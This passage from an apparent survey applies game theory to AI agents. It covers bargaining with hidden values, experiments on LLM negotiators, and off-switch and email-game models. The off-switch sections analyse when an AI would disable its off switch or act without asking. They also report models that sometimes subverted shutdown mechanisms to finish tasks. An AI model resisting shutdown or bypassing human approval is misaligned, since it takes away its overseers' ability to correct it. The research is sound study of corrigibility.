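A perfectly rational seller could lie just enough to keep its complaint rate at the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that this would mislead about 2% of buyers under their standard assumptions, and 12.5% if satisfied buyers complained four times as often. Models told to use this strategy lied far too much and lost their reputations. The penalty stops working if misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones, because complaints then can't separate liars from honest sellers.

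## Bargaining over time with a hidden valuation

Under the split-the-difference rule, the game ends without a trade if the buyer bids less than the seller asks. In most real negotiations, they would try again. But a buyer who expects a better offer later has less reason to accept the current one. In the simplest model of this problem, only the buyer's value is hidden and only the seller makes offers.

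### Two prices

The seller's cost is zero, and the buyer's value v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller names a price p₁. If the buyer refuses, the seller names a second price p₂, and if the buyer refuses again, there is no trade. Both sides have the discount factor δ. The seller can't commit to its second price in advance, so one has to work backwards from it:

1. A buyer gets v − p₁ by accepting the first price and δ(v − p₂) by waiting for the second. Raising v by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first amount but only 0.1δ to the second. There is therefore a cutoff k, and buyers with values above k accept the first price.
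2. After a refusal, the seller infers that the value lies between 0 and k. A price of p₂ then sells with probability (k − p₂)/k, so the most profitable second price is k/2.
3. A buyer with a value of exactly k must be indifferent, so k − p₁ = δ(k − k/2). This gives p₁ = k(1 − δ/2).
4. The seller's expected profit is (1 − k) × k(1 − δ/2) + δk²/4. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = (2 − δ)/(4 − 3δ).

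For δ = 0.9, the cutoff is about 0.846, and the seller charges 0.465 and then 0.423. About 15% of buyers accept at once, 42% wait for the lower price and 42% never buy. Delay screens the buyers because those with high values lose the most by getting the item later, so the price cut of 0.042 isn't enough to make them wait.

The seller's expected profit is 0.233, but the seller could earn 0.25 if it could commit to charging 0.5 both times, because half of all buyers would then accept immediately. Once a buyer has refused 0.5, though, the seller would prefer to cut the price, and buyers know this. So if a seller that cannot commit opens at 0.5, only buyers with values above 0.91 accept.

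The buyer's average payoff is 0.151, compared with 0.125 if the seller could commit. This higher payoff depends on the buyer being willing to wait. If the buyer instead uses an AI agent that accepts any price below the buyer's value, and the seller knows this, the seller charges 0.645 first and then 0.323. The seller's profit rises to 0.323, and the buyer's average payoff falls to 0.110. The agent never exceeds the buyer's price limit, but it gives up more than a quarter of the payoff the buyer could have had.

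### The Coase conjecture

Adding rounds makes the seller's problem worse. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good competes with its own future prices. If the next price cut is a day away, buyers won't pay much more today than they expect to pay tomorrow. The Coase conjecture is that as offers become more frequent, the opening price falls towards the seller's cost or the lowest value a buyer might have, whichever is higher.

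When the seller in the example above can make unlimited offers, one equilibrium has a simple formula. Let s be the square root of 1 − δ. The first price is s/(1 + s), each later price is the previous one divided by 1 + s, and the seller's profit is half the first price. The table assumes that waiting a year reduces the value of a payoff by 10%.

| Time between offers | First price | Seller's profit |
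|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| One month | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| One day | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole proved a version of the conjecture in 1985 for cases in which the buyer's lowest possible value exceeds the seller's cost by some margin. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved in 1986 that it also holds without such a margin, as long as a buyer's decision depends only on the current price. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that without this restriction, a seller can keep almost all of its monopoly profit. The seller keeps its price high because buyers would treat an unexpected cut as a sign that prices were about to collapse. So the prediction depends on which equilibrium one selects, as it did with costly signals.

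Two AI agents can exchange offers every few seconds, so in the first kind of equilibrium a seller's agent would earn almost nothing. A seller could avoid this by giving its agent a price the agent can't change, but this works only if buyers can verify the restriction.

People haggle in the same general pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which sellers' offers fell over time, buyers' offers rose, and more patient buyers paid less.

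### Patience when both sides make offers

When both sides make offers, patience determines how they divide the gains. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1982 for a buyer and seller who know each other's values and take turns proposing how to split a gain of 1. The proposer offers the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and making the next proposal. If the buyer proposes first, this leaves the buyer with

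(1 − δS)/(1 − δBδS),

where δB and δS are the buyer's and seller's discount factors. If both are 0.9, the buyer gets 53%. If the seller's is only 0.4, the buyer gets 94%. They agree immediately in either case, because both can work out what would follow a refusal. When one side has private information, delay can be part of the equilibrium, because a refusal can serve as a signal.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

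Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested language models in a game of this kind. A seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows which average applies, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a contract that sets a quantity and a total payment, and they can send messages with their offers. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing. Apart from the buyer's private information, the prompts gave both sides a full description of the game, including both discount factors, but did not explain the equilibrium.

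The most profitable quantity equals average demand, which is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. With normally distributed demand, a low-demand buyer breaks even if it pays about 2,160 for 40 units. A high-demand buyer could pose as a low-demand one, take the same contract, sell all 40 units for 2,400 and keep about 240. The seller therefore has to offer a high-demand buyer a better deal than that or find some other way to tell the two apart.

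When the seller makes the first offer, the benchmark is an equilibrium that Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu published in 2015. A high-demand buyer accepts the first offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. Delay separates the types, as it did with two prices. When the buyer goes first, Liang and Xu derived an equilibrium in which the buyer's opening offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts immediately. On average, agreement takes 1.25 rounds. Signalling games often have several equilibria, so rational play may allow other figures.

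The full program consisted of 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model played against a copy of itself. These pairs agreed 98.9% of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. The next table groups the models by capability, with one from each provider in each group. It shows what share of the possible gains the contracts created, before and after discounting for delay.

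| | Rounds | Gains | Gains after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle group | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Older, weaker models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Equilibrium poorly predicts how long these agents negotiate. The losses from delay look very large in the discounted figures, but those figures shrink a payoff by between 10% and 60% for each extra round. Since a round between language models takes seconds, the undiscounted figures are closer to what a firm would lose in practice, unless people have to approve each offer. Liang and Xu describe discounted efficiency as a stress test.

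Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so they largely revealed their type, as the equilibrium predicts. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed 60.5 units on average, which is about right for the average buyer but too many for low-demand buyers and too few for high-demand buyers. Low-demand buyers took only 0.2 rounds longer to agree than high-demand buyers, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium.

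High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones. A language model that classified the agents' reasoning found signs of this in about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns and 1% of low-demand buyers' turns. But high-demand buyers did it least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they would do it most. The agents seem to have understood why a buyer might hide high demand, but not when doing so would benefit them.

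### Deals that lose money

The weaker models' loss-making deals are clear failures, because the agents had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a deal 36.2% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0%, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest group, only 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the three that could reason before answering, but it was also newer, so one can't tell which difference mattered.

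In 79% of the cases that Liang and Xu examined, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's task is harder than the seller's because it has to calculate expected sales under uncertain demand, while a seller only has to check that the payment covers 30 per unit. A firm could prevent most of these losses by having ordinary software calculate the profit before its agent signs.

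### Who gets the gains

The more patient side got a larger share of the gains, as the theory predicts, but the effect was weaker than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the gains, compared with 13% in equilibrium. When the discount factors were reversed, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91%. All nine models split the gains more equally than the equilibrium does.

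Liang and Xu report that their experimental conditions explain only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and that patience accounts for 90% of that explained part. Knowing how patient both sides are therefore still leaves the outcome of any single deal mostly uncertain.

The buyer's average share of the gains also varied by provider when models played copies of themselves, from 40% with OpenAI's models to 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The next table gives the buyer's share when the three providers' most capable models played each other and themselves.

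| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu conclude that Gemini is the strongest of the three models when the buyer and seller come from different providers, because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. These averages exclude games between copies of the same model, so Gemini's buyer average includes games against Qwen, the weakest seller, while Qwen's does not. Against any given seller, Qwen was the best buyer and GPT-5.2 the worst. Against every buyer, GPT-5.2 was the best seller or within half a point of the best. A firm relying on these figures should therefore use different models for buying and selling.

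These differences largely remained when the models could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language doesn't explain them. Some models' results did change without messages; for example, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%.

### Real patience and prompted patience

In Rubinstein's model, one discount factor represents both how much delay costs a player and how the player negotiates. The two can differ when a player delegates to an agent. A firm that needs parts by Friday has a real cost of delay, which Liang and Xu call economic patience. The discount factor the firm writes into its agent's prompt is strategic patience, which it can set freely.

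They gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9, to find out which value would earn the first agent's principal the most. They calculated those earnings using the principal's true discount factor.

When the principal's real discount factor was 0.9, sellers did best on average by stating it truthfully in the prompt, with all nine models. Buyers did best by stating it truthfully with four models, and by understating it with the other five, which made the agent less patient than the principal. When the real discount factor was 0.7, sellers earned more with seven of the nine models by overstating it as 0.9. Buyers did best by telling the truth with four models, overstating with three and understating with two.

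The sellers' results fit the theory fairly well, since a player who seems more patient should get a larger share. The buyers' results don't fit, because an agent that seems impatient should get worse terms. Such an agent may also settle sooner, which spares the principal some delay, but players in Rubinstein's model settle immediately anyway.

These results may overstate what a principal could gain in practice. The opponent's prompt also stated the chosen discount factor as a fact, so the principal in effect made a claim about its patience that the opponent had to believe. Real opponents would not see the prompt and would have little reason to trust such a claim. If both principals overstated their patience, each would also face a tougher opponent, but Liang and Xu did not study that case. In their main experiment, pairs in which both agents had a discount factor of 0.9 took the most rounds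 and agreed least often, though they still agreed 98% of the time.

### Training agents to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues studied bargaining in which each side's limit is hidden from the other. Five leading models played 15,000 negotiations, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other model. The models made binding offers through a separate command, so that prices mentioned in conversation would not be mistaken for offers. In some negotiations the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal.

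The most successful AI model opened far from its own limit and then conceded gradually. It got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. The seller in the two-price model also starts high, to find out whether the buyer will pay, and then comes down. As a buyer, a cautious AI model that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gains and reached deals least often. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that even a perfect strategy could not have closed every worthwhile deal.

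A tournament at MIT seems to conflict with this finding. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to end without a deal, and that warmth was associated with better outcomes. The two findings are compatible if "aggressive" means something different in each. An agent can politely open with a demanding offer and still be willing to concede.

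Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning against a single strong opponent. After that, the models closed more deals again but lost part of their improvement in price.

The researchers trace this to the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. An agent that learns to close deals at almost any price is in a worse position than the seller who can't commit to a second price, because an opponent who knows about the training can wait for concessions. Developers could fix part of the problem by explicitly penalizing loss-making deals, as Bergemann and colleagues suggest.

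A seller with several potential buyers can also avoid cutting the price by finding someone who will pay more. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller talked privately with several buyers but had too few messages to bargain with all of them at length. Standard models tended to focus on the highest early bid, but early bids are a poor guide to what buyers will eventually pay, because a buyer with a large budget has good reason to start low. A model trained on the profit from its deals learned to probe more buyers before choosing one and earned substantially more than leading general-purpose models.

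### When the agent knows too little

So far the buyer's agent has known its principal's value exactly. Suppose instead that it knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1, and the seller knows this. The agent should accept any price up to the average value of 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and always makes a sale. The principal's average payoff falls from 0.151 to zero, and half of all principals pay more than the item is worth to them. Buyers in the two-price model make a profit because they know their value and the seller doesn't, and this agent lacks that advantage.

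Real principals tell their agents more than that, but often not much more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with one another for real belongings, without consulting the employees again. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Most people were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent guessed an employee's taste correctly, but it evidently had no information about what he owned, and it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

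Another buyer's agent, looking for a bicycle, revealed its principal's budget at the start by saying it had up to $100 to spend. This probably did little harm, since every participant had received the same budget.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well a short conversation conveys someone's preferences. Employees in six offices traded books through agents after a five-minute chat. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for bargaining, because an agent can't tell which trades to refuse unless it knows which of two books its principal prefers. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information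 about people, not because they traded badly.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively had little effect in Project Deal. People who asked for it were no more likely to sell their items, and as buyers they paid no less. As sellers they received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews, and their items may also have been better. An agent learns something about its principal's payoffs from an asking price, but not from an instruction to haggle hard. This may be why stated patience, which is also a number in the payoffs, had a large effect in the supply-chain experiment.

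The choice of model mattered more than the bargaining instructions in both of Anthropic's markets. In Project Deal, where the median price was $12, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

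People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku, rating their deals 4.05 and 4.06 respectively on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A principal who can't see what the other model would have achieved can't easily tell whether a poor result is due to the negotiator or the market.

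A better briefing doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but bought the phone for $900.

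## The off-switch game with private information

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can ask before it acts. Asking might have kept one buyer in Project Deal from ending up with a second, identical snowboard. But it also gives the principal a chance to stop the agent. Some researchers worry that an AI with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal afterward. The off-switch game shows when an AI would leave the human in control. In its standard form, the human and the AI want the same outcome and differ only in what they know.

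### A human who knows what the action is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI considering a single action. The AI can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide whether to allow the action. The human knows the action's value to her, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive that value if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts this in Harsanyi's form, with the value drawn at random at the start.

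Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the AI waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 on average. An AI that was 99% sure the action was good would get 0.98 by acting and 0.99 by waiting, so it would still wait, but would gain only 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad, because the human's decision works like free information, which can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

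The result depends on the human knowing the action's value and never choosing wrongly. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting yields 0.6 − e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. For the AI that is 99% sure, e has to be below 0.01. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the AI defers only to a human who errs less often than it would itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

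The gain from asking, which is 0.4 for the first AI and 0.01 for the second, must also exceed any loss from asking. And the human must be the AI's only source of information about the action's value. If the AI could learn it some other way, it might disable the switch, learn the value and then decide. This does no harm if the AI learns the value correctly, but if it gets the value wrong, nobody can stop it.

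### When the AI also has private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Chance draws a state of the world from a distribution that both players know, and each player privately observes something about the state. The AI then acts, switches itself off or waits, and if it waits, the human allows or stops the action. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Garber and colleagues look for optimal play, the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

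In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it yields 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
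| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

But given these responses, the AI has no reason to ask about legacy code, because the human would allow it only on version 2.0, where the code fails. Asking would yield −0.5 on average, while running the code immediately yields 1. With modern code, asking yields 2.5 and running it immediately yields 0. In optimal play, the AI therefore runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average payoff of 1.75. Half the time, the AI gives the human no chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same payoffs.

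Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, and never needs to wait if the human knows nothing useful that it doesn't. But telling the human more doesn't always make the AI wait more, as a second example shows. In that example, the computer runs one of three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or B.

| | Code A | Code B |
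|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always waits for her approval, she allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, she also allows the code on version 1.1, where B is worth 3. Asking about A then no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1, and it forfeits the gain of 1 on version 1.0, where she still blocks the code. The AI therefore runs A without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. If the AI always waited, the average would be 7/6.

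Making the AI less informed can also lead it to ask permission in fewer cases. In a third example, a bug-fixing assistant that can tell few, some and many bugs apart asks permission when there are few or some. If it can't tell some from many, it asks only when there are few.

### Why a few messages can mean fewer questions

In the file example, suppose the AI could tell the human which code it has. She would allow legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, so the AI could wait every time. The average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that adding messages never lowers the payoff from optimal play, because the players can always ignore them. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it is optimal for the AI to always wait.

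A limited set of messages can have the opposite effect on waiting. The game below adapts one of theirs, with one payoff changed to break a tie. An AI has one of three software updates, and the human has one of four types of machine. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The AI knows only which update it has, and the human knows only their machine's type.

| | Update A | Update B | Update C |
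|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Machine 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without messages, the AI always asks, and the human allows updates only on machine 4. The average payoff is 60/12 = 5. If the AI can show a red or green light when it asks, the best use of the light is to distinguish A from B, because confusing them does so much damage. That leaves no signal for C, which does little damage anywhere, so the AI installs C without asking. The average payoff is then 79/12, or about 6.58. With a third color, the AI could identify every update and would again always ask, for an average payoff of about 6.92.

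In Garber and colleagues' family of such games, update C can be as common as one likes, so a single extra message can turn an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. A designer could instead require the AI to ask every time. This would lower the payoff only from 6.58 to 6.50 with two colors, but from 1.75 to 1 in the file example. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

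### Learning from the human's choices

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human sends the message. Her type consists of her taste and her tendency to err, and the message is a record of her past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred. The AI estimates her taste from this record, then adopts a new recipe, keeps the old one or defers to her. Unlike the sender in an ordinary signalling game, she moves again if the AI defers. The paper therefore extends perfect Bayesian equilibrium to cover this last move. Her final choice must also maximize her payoff, and the AI takes that choice into account when it decides whether to defer.

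In the basic version, each type can send only one message, so the human has no choice about what to reveal. Suppose the record leaves the AI with a normally distributed belief about how much better the new recipe is than the old one, with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose also that the human misjudges each recipe by a random error with standard deviation σ. Compared with keeping the old recipe, adopting the new one is worth m. By Benavoli and colleagues' formulas, deferring is worth

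m × Φ(m/k) + (s²/k) × φ(m/k), where k = √(s² + 2σ²).

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is that variable's density. The table shows the value of deferring when m is 0.5.

| AI's uncertainty (s) | Human never errs (σ = 0) | Human errs (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Adopting the new recipe immediately is worth 0.50. The AI therefore loses nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, but it defers to the erring human only in the first row. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes random errors, and an uncertain AI may or may not. If the act of deferring also lowers the AI's payoff, an AI with no uncertainty doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

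They also simulated 1,000 human tastes and gave AIs 30 noisy choices from each. An AI that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. This follows from the theorem, since such an AI treats its estimate as certain however little evidence it has. AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and calculating it more precisely made little difference.

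In another version of the model, the human may be unable to rank two options. She picks one only if it is better by more than some threshold, and otherwise names both. The payoff from deferring may then be a pair of values. A cautious AI defers only if the lower value is at least as good as the better of acting and doing nothing, while a more lenient one requires this only of the higher value. An AI that knows her taste exactly never defers when the options are too close for her to rank. In this version the human can choose her message, and honesty is always best for her because the AI shares her preferences.

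Forcing people to choose can hide this kind of indecision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that a human who has to choose between options she can't compare will look error-prone to the AI, because she may choose differently the next time. The AI then has less reason to defer to her. Developers usually force such choices when they collect preferences to train language models, by asking people which of two answers is better.

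### If the AI's prior is wrong

These models assume that both players know the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. In the first example, suppose the AI puts the probability of a good action at 0.99 when the true probability is 0.6, and the human errs 5% of the time. The AI acts without waiting for her because it thinks she is more likely to be wrong than it is. Acting yields 0.2 on average, while waiting would have yielded 0.55. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an uncertain AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would reveal our actual preferences.

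Developers can't solve this simply by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The average payoff was highest when the AI was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but choose worse actions, and the loss was greater when it had more options.

### If the players don't coordinate

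Optimal play also requires the human and the AI to settle on the same plan. The file example has a second equilibrium, in which the AI asks only about legacy code and never runs modern code. When it asks, the human assumes the code is legacy and lets it run only on version 1.0. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but the average payoff is 0.75, less than if the AI always asked. Because they share goals, both players prefer the better equilibrium, but they can't tell from those goals which one they are in. Garber and colleagues also show that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard in general.

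*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can happen when the human doesn't treat a question as evidence. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item at high speed. Grabbing it at that speed is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot knows whether the shelf is damaged, but the operator doesn't and puts the probability of damage at 0.3. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop it if the shelf is damaged.

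If both understand that the robot asks only about damaged shelves, a question warns the operator of damage. Asking about a damaged shelf is then worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. But an operator who treats questions as routine calculates that the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and allows it. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall. The intuitive criterion would rule out the operator's mistake, because a robot at a sound shelf could only lose by asking. Tong shows that an operator can also learn from accidents, or from a robot that keeps asking after she ignores its first warning.

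If a human ignores what a question reveals, giving her more information can lower the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that an AI acting in her interest could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

### If the AI has other goals

None of these results guarantees that an AI with different goals will defer. Suppose the AI gets the human's value plus a bonus k whenever the action goes ahead, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing tasks. If the human never errs, disabling the switch changes the outcome only when she would have used it, so the AI disables it if k is greater than the average harm she would have prevented in those cases. In the first example that harm is 1, so the AI waits if k is 0.9 but not if k is 1.1, however confident it is that the action is good.

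If the AI's goals have nothing to do with the human's, uncertainty about what she wants gives it no reason to wait. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override only hinders an AI that treats its goal as settled. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) doesn't assume shared payoffs. Its three theorems suggest that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. A later paper by Benavoli and colleagues cites experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

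Garber and colleagues' examples show that acting without permission doesn't prove that an AI has bad goals. But an AI with bad goals could also claim that its private information justified acting, and a human who can't see that information can't check the claim. The guarantee that more messages never hurt also depends on shared payoffs. An AI with different goals has a reason to mislead the human, as the biased adviser does, and the human might no longer want to reveal her preferences honestly.

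Other proposals could make an AI defer even if it were certain what the human wanted. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and changes the AI's payoffs. Benavoli and colleagues' later paper gives shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh disobeying one. Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between shorter and longer periods of operation. Developers would still have to find a way to give an AI these preferences.

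## What the players know about each other

The off-switch models, like all the earlier models, assume that the players know which game they are in. The players may not know each other's types, but they know the possible payoffs and the prior, and each knows that the other knows them. This assumption is often too strong, because messages get lost and people have little idea how an AI agent will play. The models also assume that nobody can read an opponent's strategy before choosing a move. That may be wrong for software, which others can sometimes copy, run and read.

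### The electronic mail game

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. If two delivery agents each get a private notice that a road is closed, the closure is mutual knowledge, but neither can be sure that the other got the notice. If they both read the notice on a screen while watching each other read it, the closure is common knowledge.

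Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a very long exchange of confirmations may not bring two agents close enough to common knowledge. Suppose the agents have to meet to exchange cargo, and each picks the usual route or a detour.

| | Road open (60% of days) | Road closed (40% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the usual route | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both take the detour | 0 each | 1 each |
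| Only one takes the detour | −2 for that agent, 0 for the other | −2 for that agent, 0 for the other |

If the state of the road were common knowledge, they could earn 1 every day. But only agent 1 learns whether the road is closed. If it is, agent 1's computer sends a message, agent 2's computer confirms it, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The agents see how many messages their own computers sent and then choose a route. One can work out their choices step by step:

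1. If the road is open, agent 1 takes the usual route, since the detour can't earn it more whatever agent 2 does.
2. If agent 2 hears nothing, the road is open with a probability of more than 99%, so agent 2 also takes the usual route.
3. Suppose agent 1 reports a closure and gets no confirmation. Either the report got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case agent 2 takes the usual route. The detour would therefore earn agent 1 at most 0.497 − 2 × 0.503 = −0.51, so it takes the usual route, which earns at least 0.
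4. Suppose agent 2 confirms the report and hears nothing more. Its confirmation probably got lost, which puts agent 1 in the position of step 3. Agent 2 therefore takes the usual route too.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. On a day when the road is closed, the computers send 100 messages on average, and both agents still take the closed road. They earn 0.6 a day, the same as if they couldn't communicate.

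Most people reject the induction, which repeats step 4 without end. It is hard to believe that two agents who have exchanged fifty messages about a closed road would both drive to it. People raise the same objection to the induction in the chain-store paradox, and some economists have responded by modelling players who don't carry out every step of an induction.

Such players lose very little. Suppose both agents take the detour whenever they know the road is closed. On those days, agent 1 earns 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 on average. It could raise this to 0.98 by taking the usual route when it gets no confirmation, so it gains only 0.01 from the first step of the induction. If agent 2 expects agent 1 to take that step, agent 2 gains about 0.01 by taking the next one. After enough of these small improvements, both agents earn nothing on days when the road is closed. The equilibrium is therefore doubtful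 as a prediction of what the agents will do. It is also an odd standard for judging them, because a habit that leaves both agents far better off is a mistake by that standard.

The automatic confirmations prevent coordination. If agent 1's computer sent one message and agent 2's computer never replied, agent 1 would be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and both agents could take the detour in equilibrium. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* instead restores coordination with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, and concludes that the communication protocol matters more than how many layers of knowledge the players have. The problem doesn't depend on the exact details of Rubinstein's example. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, shows that it persists with more realistic message timing and also arises with more than two players, if they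 meet publicly but never all at once.

### Guessing against chatbots

Players who know the rules still have to guess how their opponents will play, and people have much less experience with AI opponents than with human ones. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested how this affects play. In their game, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie split the prize.

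When players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to match two-thirds of the average, the target can't exceed about 67, so guessing higher makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, the target can't exceed about 44, and repeating this argument leads to an equilibrium in which everyone chooses zero. People usually choose much higher numbers. In a three-player game, for instance, someone who expects the other two to choose 50 should choose 29, because two-thirds of the average is then about 29.

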